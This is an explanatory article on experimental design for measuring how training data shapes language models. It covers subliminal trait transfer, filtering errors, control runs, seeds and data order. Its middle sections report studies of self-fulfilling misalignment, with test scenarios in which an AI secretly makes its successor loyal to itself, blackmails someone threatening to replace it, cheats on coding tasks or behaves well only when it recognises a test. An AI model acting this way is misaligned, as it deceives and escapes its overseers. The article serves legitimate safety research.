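A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up a trait that those outputs never mention. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything else, fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Often, the student answers "cat" more frequently than it did before fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) notes that the effect also occurs when the teacher acquired its trait through fine-tuning, which is the relevant case for a training source.

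The signal lies in the choice of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of it to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. A search for text about cats would not find such data, whether it used hashes, n-grams or embeddings.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only an adapter. A setting called the rank determines the adapter's size. With one model and a teacher that loved wolves, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but reached only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing. They conclude that the effect is a fragile artefact of the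 method. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in a small model when all the weights were trained, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures.

Other attempts to transfer traits between different base models failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned to count letters passed some of this skill to a student with the same base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

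A control run is therefore most at risk when its data include outputs from a model that trained on the source and shares its base model. The reliable way to exclude such outputs is to record which model wrote each synthetic document. Where no record exists, Hu and colleagues' method may help. It searches for the written instruction that makes a dataset most probable, and it identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 trials. Most of these experiments fine-tune a student on thousands of outputs from a single teacher, so they give little idea of how much of a trait would survive in a pretraining mix with trillions of other tokens.

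### How detection errors change the estimate

Missed copies leave part of the source in the control run. Suppose the treated run has *N* exposures to the source, each one a pass over one copy of a document, and a fraction *r* of them remains in the control run. If *f(n)* is the effect of *n* exposures compared with none, the test estimates

$$f(N) - f(rN).$$

Let *N* be 100 and *r* a quarter. If the effect is proportional to the number of exposures, the test finds three quarters of it. This case can be realistic: when Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers up to 32 times, the gain in the probability that the model gave to their text grew almost exactly in proportion. If the effect saturates early, for example as

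$$f(n) = M(1 - e^{-n/5}),$$

where *M* is the maximum effect, the 25 remaining exposures already produce 99.3% of *M*. The test then finds less than 1% of the effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the source does nothing. The bias is not inevitable, since a behaviour that appears only after 50 exposures would be absent from the control run and the test would find the whole effect.

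Near-copies can make the fraction of the source that remains much larger than a count of exact copies suggests. Suppose an experimenter deletes 1,000 exact copies of a SlimPajama sequence but misses 3,000 near-copies, each equivalent to 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy. The control run then keeps the equivalent of 1,800 to 2,400 exposures. Even if the effect is proportional to exposure, the test measures only 29 to 36% of the full effect.

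Matching too broadly causes a different error, because the control run then also lacks material that does not belong to the source. The experiment measures the effect of everything the filter removed, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of the source alone. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a blocklist to remove text about AI, and the blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Related text can affect the result. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training examples most similar to ZebraLogic puzzles, its score fell from 37% to 23%.

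Rare sources are especially prone to this error. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. Their judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5.5% of non-duplicates and catches 90% of duplicates. If it checked a million examples against one problem, it would flag 360 duplicates and about 55,000 non-duplicates. If an embedding search first narrowed the million to 1,000 examples, including 400 duplicates, the judge would flag 360 duplicates and only 33 non-duplicates. However, any duplicates the search missed would stay in the data.

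The experimenter should estimate both error rates by hand-labelling a sample. The sample has to include documents that the filter left in, because any missed copies are among them. If the budget allows, a second control run with a broader rule is more informative. Suppose the model deceives its user in 30% of test conversations after training on the full data, in 28% without the forum's files, and in 21% without any copy or paraphrase of its threads. Removing only the files lowers the rate by 2 points, and removing the content wherever it occurs lowers it by 9. The 9 points include any effect of removing the unrelated text that the broader filter also caught.

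## What should replace the source in the control run?

The simplest control run trains on the documents that remain after the inclusion rule removes the source, but it then also has fewer tokens and fewer training steps than the treated run. Tice and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, which takes roughly 119,200 steps, and their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the text. If they had deleted the flagged documents without replacing them, the model would have trained on 46.5 billion fewer tokens and taken about 11,100 fewer steps.

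Deletion also disturbs the learning rate, which in their recipe falls along a cosine curve from 0.0003 to 0.000012. If the experimenter keeps the original curve and stops when the data run out, the rate ends at about one and a half times its intended value. If the experimenter shortens the curve to fit the smaller dataset, the rate falls faster and is about 30% lower than in the treated run by step 80,000. Either way, the two models train on the documents they share at different learning rates.

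Removing text also changes the mixture. With 9.3% of the text gone, an unchanged source that supplied 10% of the data now supplies 11%.

The usual remedy is to make the comparison *budget-matched*, so that every arm has the same number of training tokens and steps. In the control run, the experimenter replaces the source with other text, called replacement material. No replacement is neutral, because removing the source from a fixed total means training more on something else. A budget-matched test therefore always estimates the effect of training on the source instead of on its replacement.

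| In the source's place | What the contrast measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a shorter run) | The source together with the extra training it provides | Steps, learning rates and shares all differ |
| Repeats of the remaining data | The source against further exposures to the rest | Repetition has effects of its own, such as more memorisation |
| Fresh text from the same mixture | The source against an equal amount of ordinary training text | Requires unused text |
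| Other text matched on topic, length and difficulty | Whatever distinguishes the source from similar text | Matching can cancel part of the effect |
| The same documents with one property edited out | The edited property | Edits can miss cases or produce odd text |
| Documents with the opposite content | One message against the other | Cannot show which message moved the model |

For a practical decision, the best control run matches what the developer would do without the source. If they would buy other data, the control run needs to use that data. If they have run out of good text and would train for less time, the control run needs to be shorter, even though a shorter run is a flawed test of the effect of the source's content.

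A researcher who wants to know which properties of the source matter needs a closer match, but not the closest possible one, because matching on a property removes that property's contribution from the estimated effect. Suppose a forum archive improves a model's reasoning because its threads are unusually difficult. If the researcher replaces them with equally difficult text, the estimate will no longer show the benefit, and the researcher might conclude that the forum did nothing.

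### Separating topic from message

Both the message of a source and its topic can change a model. Suppose a researcher adds stories about deceitful machines to the training data and the model becomes more deceptive. The model may have learned from the stories that machines deceive, or any text about machines and honesty might have had the same effect.

An arm with stories about honest machines helps to tell these apart. In an invented example, the model deceives its user in 20% of test conversations without any stories, in 30% with the deceitful machines and in 24% with the honest ones. The two story arms have the same topic, style and number of tokens, so the 6-point gap between them comes from the message. Yet both rates are above 20%, which means that something the two sets of stories share also raised the rate. If the two messages push equally hard in opposite directions, the size of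 this shared effect is

$$\frac{y_{\text{deceitful}} + y_{\text{honest}}}{2} - y_{\text{none}} = \frac{30 + 24}{2} - 20 = 7 \text{ points},$$

and each message moves the rate by 3 points.

This assumes that the honest and deceitful messages push equally hard. If the honest message had no effect, the shared effect would be 4 points and the deceitful message would account for 6. Another run, using stories about machines that never face a choice between honesty and deceit, would measure the shared effect directly. That effect might have little to do with the topic, since the run without stories also had less training. A run with an equal number of tokens of similar stories about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would show whether the topic matters.

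### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

Tice and colleagues ran the largest published experiment of this kind to test whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, using 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining. They then tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. A model that guesses would pick the misaligned action half of the time.

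Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on blog posts, essays and podcasts (the article questions), other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers had no documents written for them so that they could test whether any effect extended to new scenarios.

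The experiment has four main arms. The unfiltered run used the web text as it was. For the filtered run, the researchers removed the flagged text about AI, then repeated documents sampled from the remaining 453.5 billion tokens to bring the total back to 500 billion. The other two runs used the unfiltered text plus either misaligned or aligned documents, with 5 billion tokens added in pretraining and half a billion in midtraining. The researchers also trained versions on these documents only in midtraining, or only in a short stage of continued training afterwards.

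| Arm | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
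| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The percentages are rates of misaligned choices. For the post-trained models, they come from tests in which the model had standing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

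On the article questions, filtering lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 31%. The filtered run repeated some of the other web text to match the budget, so this contrast compares text about AI with a second exposure to that repeated text. The filter also removed more than stories about bad AI. Its blocklist caught any document that mentioned an intelligent machine together with a negative word, as well as documents that merely contained a technical term such as "large language model". Tice and colleagues accepted many false positives to miss as little as possible. Some of the 14-point drop may therefore come from removing neutral writing about AI, or text on other subjects that the filter caught by mistake.

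Adding aligned documents changed the rate much more than adding misaligned ones. On the article questions, aligned documents lowered it from 45% to 9%, while misaligned ones raised it to 51%. On the held-out questions, aligned documents lowered it from 40% to 6%, and misaligned ones left it at 40%.

Because the researchers added these documents to the 500 billion tokens rather than replacing any of them, the two runs had about 1% more training than the unfiltered run, or about 1,200 more pretraining steps. The extra training is unlikely to explain a 36-point drop, since the run with misaligned documents had it too and its rate did not fall. Comparing the two runs with added documents avoids the problem. The gap between them, 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the held-out ones, is the study's best evidence that the message matters.

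The topic's effect is harder to determine. If the two messages have equally strong effects in opposite directions, the formula above gives a shared effect of minus 15 points on the article questions and minus 17 on the held-out ones. Documents about AI facing such choices would then lower the rate whatever the AI does in them. The same figures could also mean that the topic has no effect and that aligned examples are more instructive than misaligned ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so these documents convey both sides of the choice. The study had no arm with neutral documents, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

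The form of the documents also seems to matter. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues rewrote out-of-copyright novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories were positive about AI but improved the test scores much less than the scenario documents did. The researchers suggest this may be mainly because the scenario documents closely resembled the test questions, though it's also true that most of the novels' text was plot and scenery.

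The effects of filtering and adding aligned documents overlap, much as the effects of the two sources did in the earlier example of the forum archive and the story collection. When the researchers added aligned documents to the filtered data, the rate on the article questions was 4%. Filtering therefore lowers the rate by 14 points without aligned documents and by 5 points with them.

Documents added late in training had a stronger effect on the base model, even though there were far fewer of them. But the arms with continued training need their own control. Their extra stage mixed half a billion tokens of documents with half a billion tokens replayed from midtraining, and it raised the learning rate again after midtraining had lowered it to zero. The unfiltered model had no such stage. Continuing training on a billion replayed tokens, without any documents, would have shown how much of the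 change came from the additional training. The comparison between the two continued arms, 73.5% against 0.9%, does not depend on that run.

### What happened after post-training

All of these models then went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million sample conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The aligned documents still helped afterwards. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

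The misaligned documents produced a stranger result. The model that trained on them throughout ended up at 21%, well below the unfiltered model, while the one that trained on them only late in training ended up at 42 or 43%, well above it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier for post-training to correct. They also report that the rate for the model trained on these documents throughout had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. They found no obvious error in the set-up that would explain the drop.

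Chance variation between training runs is another possible explanation, because there was only one run per arm. The study's standard errors, mostly 1 or 2 points, measure how much scores vary across eight prompt formats (four wordings, each with the answers in both orders). They don't measure how much the model would change if the researchers trained it again with another seed. The runs with documents throughout also had their data reshuffled, so the documents weren't the only difference between them and the unfiltered run.

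Tice and colleagues reply that they could not afford to repeat the runs. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which they price at $35,000. They cite research that found training to be surprisingly stable across seeds, and they tried to account for variation by using several prompt wordings and testing checkpoints throughout midtraining. They accept that the new order may have caused fluctuations in the models' general abilities, which fell by 2 to 4 points on average in the runs with aligned documents, but argue that these changes are too small to explain the main results.

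The reply is convincing for the largest effect but weak for the small ones. Aligned documents lowered the base model's rate at all three points of insertion, and again in three more runs on the filtered data. Some of these runs share a checkpoint, so they are not six independent trials, but a drop this large would be very unlikely to occur six times by chance. The rise from 45% to 51% with misaligned documents and the benefit of filtering without added documents each rest on a single pair of runs. The study's scores on PIQA, a test of reasoning, show why a single pair is risky. After post-training, the unfiltered model scored 66% and the one with aligned documents throughout scored 55%, which suggests that the documents hurt reasoning, but the model trained on filtered data plus the same documents scored 66%.

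Another weakness of the unfiltered run as a baseline is that the researchers reused its pretrained checkpoint from an earlier project. That checkpoint was also the most inclined of all their base models to choose an answer by its position. A model that always chooses the first option scores 50% when the answers appear in both orders, so this bias pushes the baseline's rate up towards 50%. The bias was moderate for most prompts and cannot explain much of a 36-point gap, but it could add a point or two to every difference measured against the unfiltered run.

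### The follow-up at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then received the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents.

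They then tested the models on questions that were less and less like the training documents. On the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences between the three models were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

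The order did not hold on seven chat tests, which covered matters such as deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and willingness to blackmail a person who threatens to replace the model. The two document arms scored about the same on five of them. The aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, and the misaligned documents on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both arms matched or beat the model without documents on all seven.

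The agentic tests, in which the model acts over several steps, included coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating and situations that encouraged it to break rules in secret. The model with aligned documents did best on some tests and worst on another, and the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped on the chat tests by making alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. The pattern fits an effect of the shared topic. The post-trained models of Tice and colleagues that had documents throughout training behaved similarly, as both scored better than the unfiltered model. Their models with late documents did not fit the pattern, even though OpenAI also added its documents late.

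The design cannot show that the documents' topic was responsible. Both document arms received 340 million more tokens of training than the model without documents, and the added text had a polished, synthetic style. Either difference could explain the result, and an arm trained on synthetic articles about an unrelated subject would have tested this. OpenAI also raises the possibility that documents like these help a model recognise when it is being tested, so that it behaves better in the test without being better aligned, which would also raise the scores of both document arms.

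The results also contradict the earlier study less than they may seem to. They come from one run per arm, with about a sixteenth of the documents that the earlier models trained on throughout, and OpenAI notes that this may have been too few. But they do limit the claim, because the message of the documents clearly affected answers to questions that closely resembled the documents, but had no consistent effect on the kinds of behaviour that users of an assistant would encounter.

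### Editing the documents

A synthetic document written to carry a message differs from natural text in many ways. Nadkarni and colleagues stay closer to the original data. They select test items on which the model shows a behaviour, search a short stretch of pretraining for documents that might be responsible, and swap or edit those documents before repeating the stretch. They keep everything else the same, including the learning-rate schedule, the order of the other documents and the internal state of the training program.

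One case study looked at whether models knew facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers took facts that two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, had just learned, and found the documents in the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both names in the fact. They replaced these with unrelated documents from the next stretch. Over 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals, and the rest were only slightly longer. The control run was therefore budget-matched almost document by document, using fresh text from the same mixture.

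Replacing the documents that mentioned both names, at most 4.7% of those in the stretch, made the models worse at the selected facts, but their accuracy remained 31 to 66 points above that of always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned *either* name.

The broader swap is harder to interpret because it replaced 17 to 44% of the documents and up to 53% of the tokens. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that removing so much text can change the data's overall word frequencies and subject matter. They measured the change in token frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the original and altered data have identical frequencies and 1 if they have no tokens in common. It was at most 0.017 for the narrow swap and between 0.047 and 0.096 for the broad one. Experimenters can compute this divergence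 before training to see how far a replacement shifts the mixture.

The models' accuracy on the control items, which were all the other facts in the test, hardly changed even after the broad swap. Removing the documents therefore seems to have affected knowledge of the selected facts and not knowledge in general. Control items are easy to add to a control run because they need no further training.

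A variant of the experiment separates topic from content. The researchers replaced the source with documents that expressed the same type of relation about other names, such as another country and its capital, instead of with unrelated text. The result was much the same as with random documents, so the models had needed text about Paris and France, not just text about capitals.

Another case study changed single words. Both models were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when the sentence fitted a stereotype about a profession. For professions with this bias, the researchers swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns in every document that mentioned the profession, then repeated the training. The swap changed between 4.5 and 12.1% of the documents, but no more than 0.7% of the tokens. The bias shrank in both models, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female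 professions.

Because the documents stayed in the data, their topic, length and difficulty cannot explain the result. The experiment isolates the effect of the pronouns, but it does not show what the model would be like without the documents. The program also swapped pronouns whether or not they referred to the person with the profession. An edited text can therefore have a man's name followed by "she", and a model might respond to that mismatch as well as to the new balance of pronouns.

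Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each training run three to five times, which was practical because the runs were only 150 to 500 steps long and came early in pretraining. They measured the effects at the end of those runs. With further training, the model may learn the missing facts or regain the bias from later text.

### Opposites and doses

A single edit shows that a property matters, and several versions of the edit can show how, as in Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026). English speakers say "she donated the books to the library" but not "she donated the library the books", although "she gave the library the books" is fine. One theory, statistical preemption, is that people learn to reject the odd form because they keep hearing the usual form where the odd one would have worked just as well.

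The researchers tested the theory by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on sentences with ten such verbs. Each arm had 5,000 sentences, and the researchers repeated the training with five seeds. They measured the model's average surprisal for the unusual form minus its average surprisal for the usual one. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word, so a larger difference means a stronger preference for the usual form. The difference was about 0.9 bits per word before fine-tuning.

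| Arm | Fine-tuning sentences | Change in the preference (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Attenuated | Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Reversed | Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control | Balanced sentences with ten other verbs | +0.03 |

The control arm, which the OpenAI experiment lacked, suggests that fine-tuning on sentences of this kind does little by itself. Guo and colleagues added the reversed arm because any model that learns from frequencies will change when the frequencies change, so the amplified arm alone would prove very little. They argue that if this were the full explanation, tripling the unusual form should have an equal and opposite effect to tripling the usual one. Their theory predicts a larger effect for the usual form, and the results agree with it, at 0.73 bits for the usual form and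 0.29 bits for the unusual one.

The paper acknowledges that the asymmetry has other possible causes. GPT-2 had already trained on a lot of text in which the usual forms dominate, so the amplified sentences reinforced what it had learned, while the reversed sentences contradicted it. A model without that history might respond more evenly, but testing this would require controlling the data from the start of training.

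The order of the two negative effects shows how easily an "opposite" arm can be less opposite than its name suggests. Suppose a verb occurs 80 times in the usual form and 20 times in the unusual one. Tripling the unusual form brings it to 60, which is still a minority. Equalising the two forms changes the balance more, so the attenuated arm could well move the model further than the reversed arm. An experimenter who builds an opposite arm should therefore report the resulting mixture as well as the factor by which one part grew.

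## Should the two runs share a seed and a data order?

A treated run and a control run can share a seed and still get different batches. Before training, a program usually joins the documents end to end and cuts the stream into chunks of equal length, such as 4,096 tokens. If an experimenter deletes a 1,000-token document, every later document shifts 1,000 tokens earlier, so every later chunk starts and ends at a different point in the text.

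The deletion can also change the order of the remaining data. In the midtraining stage of OLMo 2 that Banaei and colleagues repeated, the data loader (the program that feeds text to the model) used the seed to shuffle about 12.6 million chunks, then read 512 of them at each step. With one chunk fewer, the same seed would have produced an unrelated order. Runs with and without that chunk would start from the same weights but train on different batches from the first step.

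### Keeping every other chunk in place

The remedy is to fix the order of the chunks first and exchange text afterwards:

1. Pack the full data, including the source, into chunks once, and save the tokens of each chunk.
2. Shuffle the chunks with the chosen seed and save the sequence. Each place in it is a position.
3. Mark the positions whose chunks contain text from the source.
4. For the control run, overwrite the source's tokens with exactly as many tokens of replacement material, and leave all other tokens alone.
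5. Feed both sequences to the training program in this order, without shuffling again.

To add a source to data that lack it, an experimenter chooses positions in the data order and, in the treated run, replaces the ordinary text there with text from the source.

Banaei and colleagues replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks their run used. Where a document did not fill its last chunk, they kept the original tokens in the remaining space. To avoid changing the loader's code, they calculated the order in which it would read a new set of files, then wrote each chunk into the slot the loader would reach at the right moment.

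Other random choices can also differ between the two runs. Some recipes use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Programs often make such choices by taking the next number from one long random series shared by several parts of the program. If a replacement document uses one more number than the original did, every later choice changes. Calculating each number from the seed, the position and the purpose, for example "seed 42, position 810,000, dropout", prevents this because the choice at each position no longer depends on what happened before it. The OLMo 2 recipe has no dropout, but the researchers still used separately named random streams to decide which documents to insert and where.

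One difference remains. If a chunk contains the end of a source document and the start of another, the model reads the second document after different text in the two runs, unless the recipe prevents it from attending across document boundaries.

### Making training bit-identical

Two runs with the same data, data order and starting weights can still produce different models because computers round numbers. The common bf16 format has too few digits to represent 257, so it rounds it to 256. Adding 256 and 1 and then another 1 therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can vary with the number of GPUs, the software and sometimes the timing of the hardware.

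Bit-identical training produces exactly the same weights every time. It generally requires the same type and number of GPUs, the same division of each batch among them, the same software versions and numerical precision, and routines that always add numbers in the same order. A run that stops and resumes has to restore the internal state of the training program as well as the weights. The experimenter can check that training is bit-identical by running it twice with no changes and comparing hashes of the weights.

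Banaei and colleagues could not meet these conditions because their control was a run that the Allen Institute for AI had already released. The institute had used 256 GPUs, while they used 16 and different routines for parts of the calculation, so the two models would have differed somewhat even without the inserted documents. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the change they saw on documents that neither model had trained on, but they point out that the change was largest for scientific papers, which made up most of the inserted text. Repeating the control on their own machines would have separated the two explanations, but it would have required another full run.

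Runs don't need to be perfectly deterministic when results are averaged over many of them, because rounding differences that affect both arms alike only add noise. Systematic differences between the arms are more serious. If all the treated runs use one computing cluster and all the control runs use another, the effect of the source can't be separated from the effect of the cluster. An experimenter who needs both clusters can avoid this by keeping the two runs of each pair on the same one.

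### How much pairing helps

Paired runs share a seed and differ only where the design says so. Their benefit depends on how similar their outcomes are. Let *T* and *C* be the outcomes of a treated and a control run, each with variance σ² across seeds, and let ρ be the correlation between them across pairs. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is ρσ². So

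$$\operatorname{Var}(T - C) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Averaging over *n* pairs divides this variance by *n*. Suppose a model's deception rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across seeds.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of one pair's difference | Pairs needed for the same precision, relative to independent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 points | 10% |
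| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 50% |
| 0 | 4.2 points | 100% |
| −0.3 | 4.8 points | 130% |

Pairing therefore helps only if ρ is positive. Training can magnify a tiny difference between the arms until the shared seed hardly matters, so ρ may be close to zero even though starting weights that help one arm should also help the other.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same seed but multiplied one weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing just the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

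These rates give a rough estimate of ρ for single predictions. By the same reasoning as in the formula, the disagreement within a pair should be about 1 − ρ times the disagreement between independent runs, so ρ is about 0.01. After much shorter training, the altered pairs disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of images and the independent ones on about 8.5%, so ρ was between 0.12 and 0.18. The correlation between overall scores could differ from both estimates. It is unclear which case is the better guide to language models, which train for many steps but see most of their text only once or a few times.

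The timing of the difference also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, slightly altered the copy's weights, and trained both versions deterministically on identical batches. They compared the results using measures such as the loss barrier, which is how far the loss (prediction error) rises above a straight line between the two models' losses when their weights are mixed in various proportions. A barrier near zero suggests that training led both models to the same region of good solutions.

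Altering a single weight created a barrier when done early in training, but not when done later. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied between tasks, and further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Pairing is therefore more promising for a source that enters in midtraining or fine-tuning than for one that appears in the first batches of pretraining. A large source can change almost every batch, which is a much bigger disturbance than altering one weight.

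### One row in one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested how far a single training example can change a language model. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. Training took 9,536 steps, and each batch had 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At step 200, they replaced one row in three of the conditions. The fourth, the "twin", kept the original row.

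The new row contained one of three 194-token passages, surrounded by fixed text. The first was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training data. The second was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist whose name never occurs there. The third was a string of random characters. The researchers matched the two prose passages so that they changed the batch's gradient, from which the training program calculates its update, by almost the same amount.

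They hashed the weights at step 199, just before the replacement. For every seed, all four models had identical hashes, even though the runs were split between two machines. Each of the eight seeds gave a different hash. Any later difference between models with the same seed therefore came from the replaced row.

The models learned the passages from one exposure. Fifty steps later, the models trained on the Harrington passage predicted it better than those trained on the Nicol passage, by 0.039 nats per token, and the Nicol-trained models predicted the Nicol passage better by 0.044 nats. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and with gains of this size the models gave the right tokens about 4% more probability on average. Both gains appeared in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009 nats, too small to distinguish from zero.

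The evidence that the models then lost what they had learned is stronger for the Harrington passage than for the Nicol passage. At the end of training, the smallest true effect that the design had an 80% chance of detecting (its minimum detectable effect) was 0.025 nats for Harrington and 0.079 for Nicol. The test would probably have detected the original gain on Harrington if it had lasted, but it could easily have missed the gain on Nicol even if it had not shrunk. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.03 nats for Harrington and −0.07 to 0.05 for Nicol, and the Nicol interval still includes the full gain of 0.044. These measurements were also exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned them in advance.

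Speck and Shepard compared the two prose conditions with each other because these models differed only in the 194 tokens of the passage, while a model and its twin differed in the whole row. At the end of training, the largest difference between a group of models and their twins was on a passage that those models had never seen. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to drift common to all the models with a replaced row.

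Before training any of the 32 models, they registered the loss barrier between each model and its twin as the outcome, and asked whether it differed between the two prose passages. The average difference was 0.007, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the passages had the same effect. The minimum detectable effect was 0.032, about a fifth of the average barrier. The result therefore makes a large difference unlikely but gives little evidence about a small one. It also cannot separate the effect of truth from that of familiarity, because the passage about the known person was also the true one.

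| Models compared | Distance between final weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Harrington passage and twin | 236.9 | 0.153 |
| Nicol passage and twin | 233.4 | 0.146 |
| Random characters and twin | 234.8 | 0.145 |
| Two twins with different seeds | 532.9 | 4.93 |

Replacing the row moved the final weights 44% as far as changing the seed did, but produced a barrier only 3% as high. Random characters had the same effect on both measures as fluent prose, so any edit can make a single pair of runs differ, whatever its content. The distance between the weights also kept growing long after the passage had begun to fade, from 1.4 at step 249 to 220 at step 5,049.

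Speck and Shepard also calculated that pairing had removed almost none of the noise in the registered outcome. Across seeds, the barriers had standard deviations of 0.0161 for Harrington and 0.0236 for Nicol. If the two barriers were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.0286. The observed standard deviation was 0.0277, which implies a correlation of about 0.07.

This is weak evidence that ρ is generally near zero. With eight seeds, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.7. The barrier is also an unusual outcome because it measures a distance from the twin, whereas ρ in the formula applies to outcomes measured on each run separately, such as a deception rate.

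The passage scores show more clearly how the benefit of pairing wears off. At step 199, the difference between the two prose conditions was exactly zero in every seed. At step 249, its standard deviation across seeds was about 0.01 nats for each passage. By the end, it had more than doubled for Harrington and grown about sixfold for Nicol.

### When the model meets the source

A row seen late in training usually produces a smaller update, but the effect of a row seen early has more time to fade. In the GPT-2 experiment, the replaced row appeared just as the learning rate peaked, with more than 9,300 steps left. If it had appeared at step 8,500, the learning rate would have been about an eighth as high, with only about 1,000 steps left. These effects can offset each other, as they nearly did in the OLMo 2 experiment, but they may not under another learning-rate schedule.

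The timing of the source in training is part of the treatment, so a test of an existing recipe should leave the source where the recipe puts it. In other tests, the experimenter has three main options.

| Placement | What the test estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The same position for every seed | The effect of exposure at that point in training | The effect may differ at other points |
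| Spread evenly through the run | The effect of a source that arrives throughout training | The average hides which exposures mattered |
| A new random position for each seed | The average effect over possible positions | Differences in timing add noise between seeds |

A fixed position suits a study of how one exposure works, because every pair of runs then repeats the same event. Speck and Shepard's results tell us a good deal about exposure at step 200, but they don't show what would happen at step 5,000. Spreading the insertions through the run suits a source such as a web forum, whose pages are scattered through the data after shuffling. Banaei and colleagues balanced their insertions across ten equal parts of the run, avoided the first and last 1%, and never put two copies of the same document in one batch.

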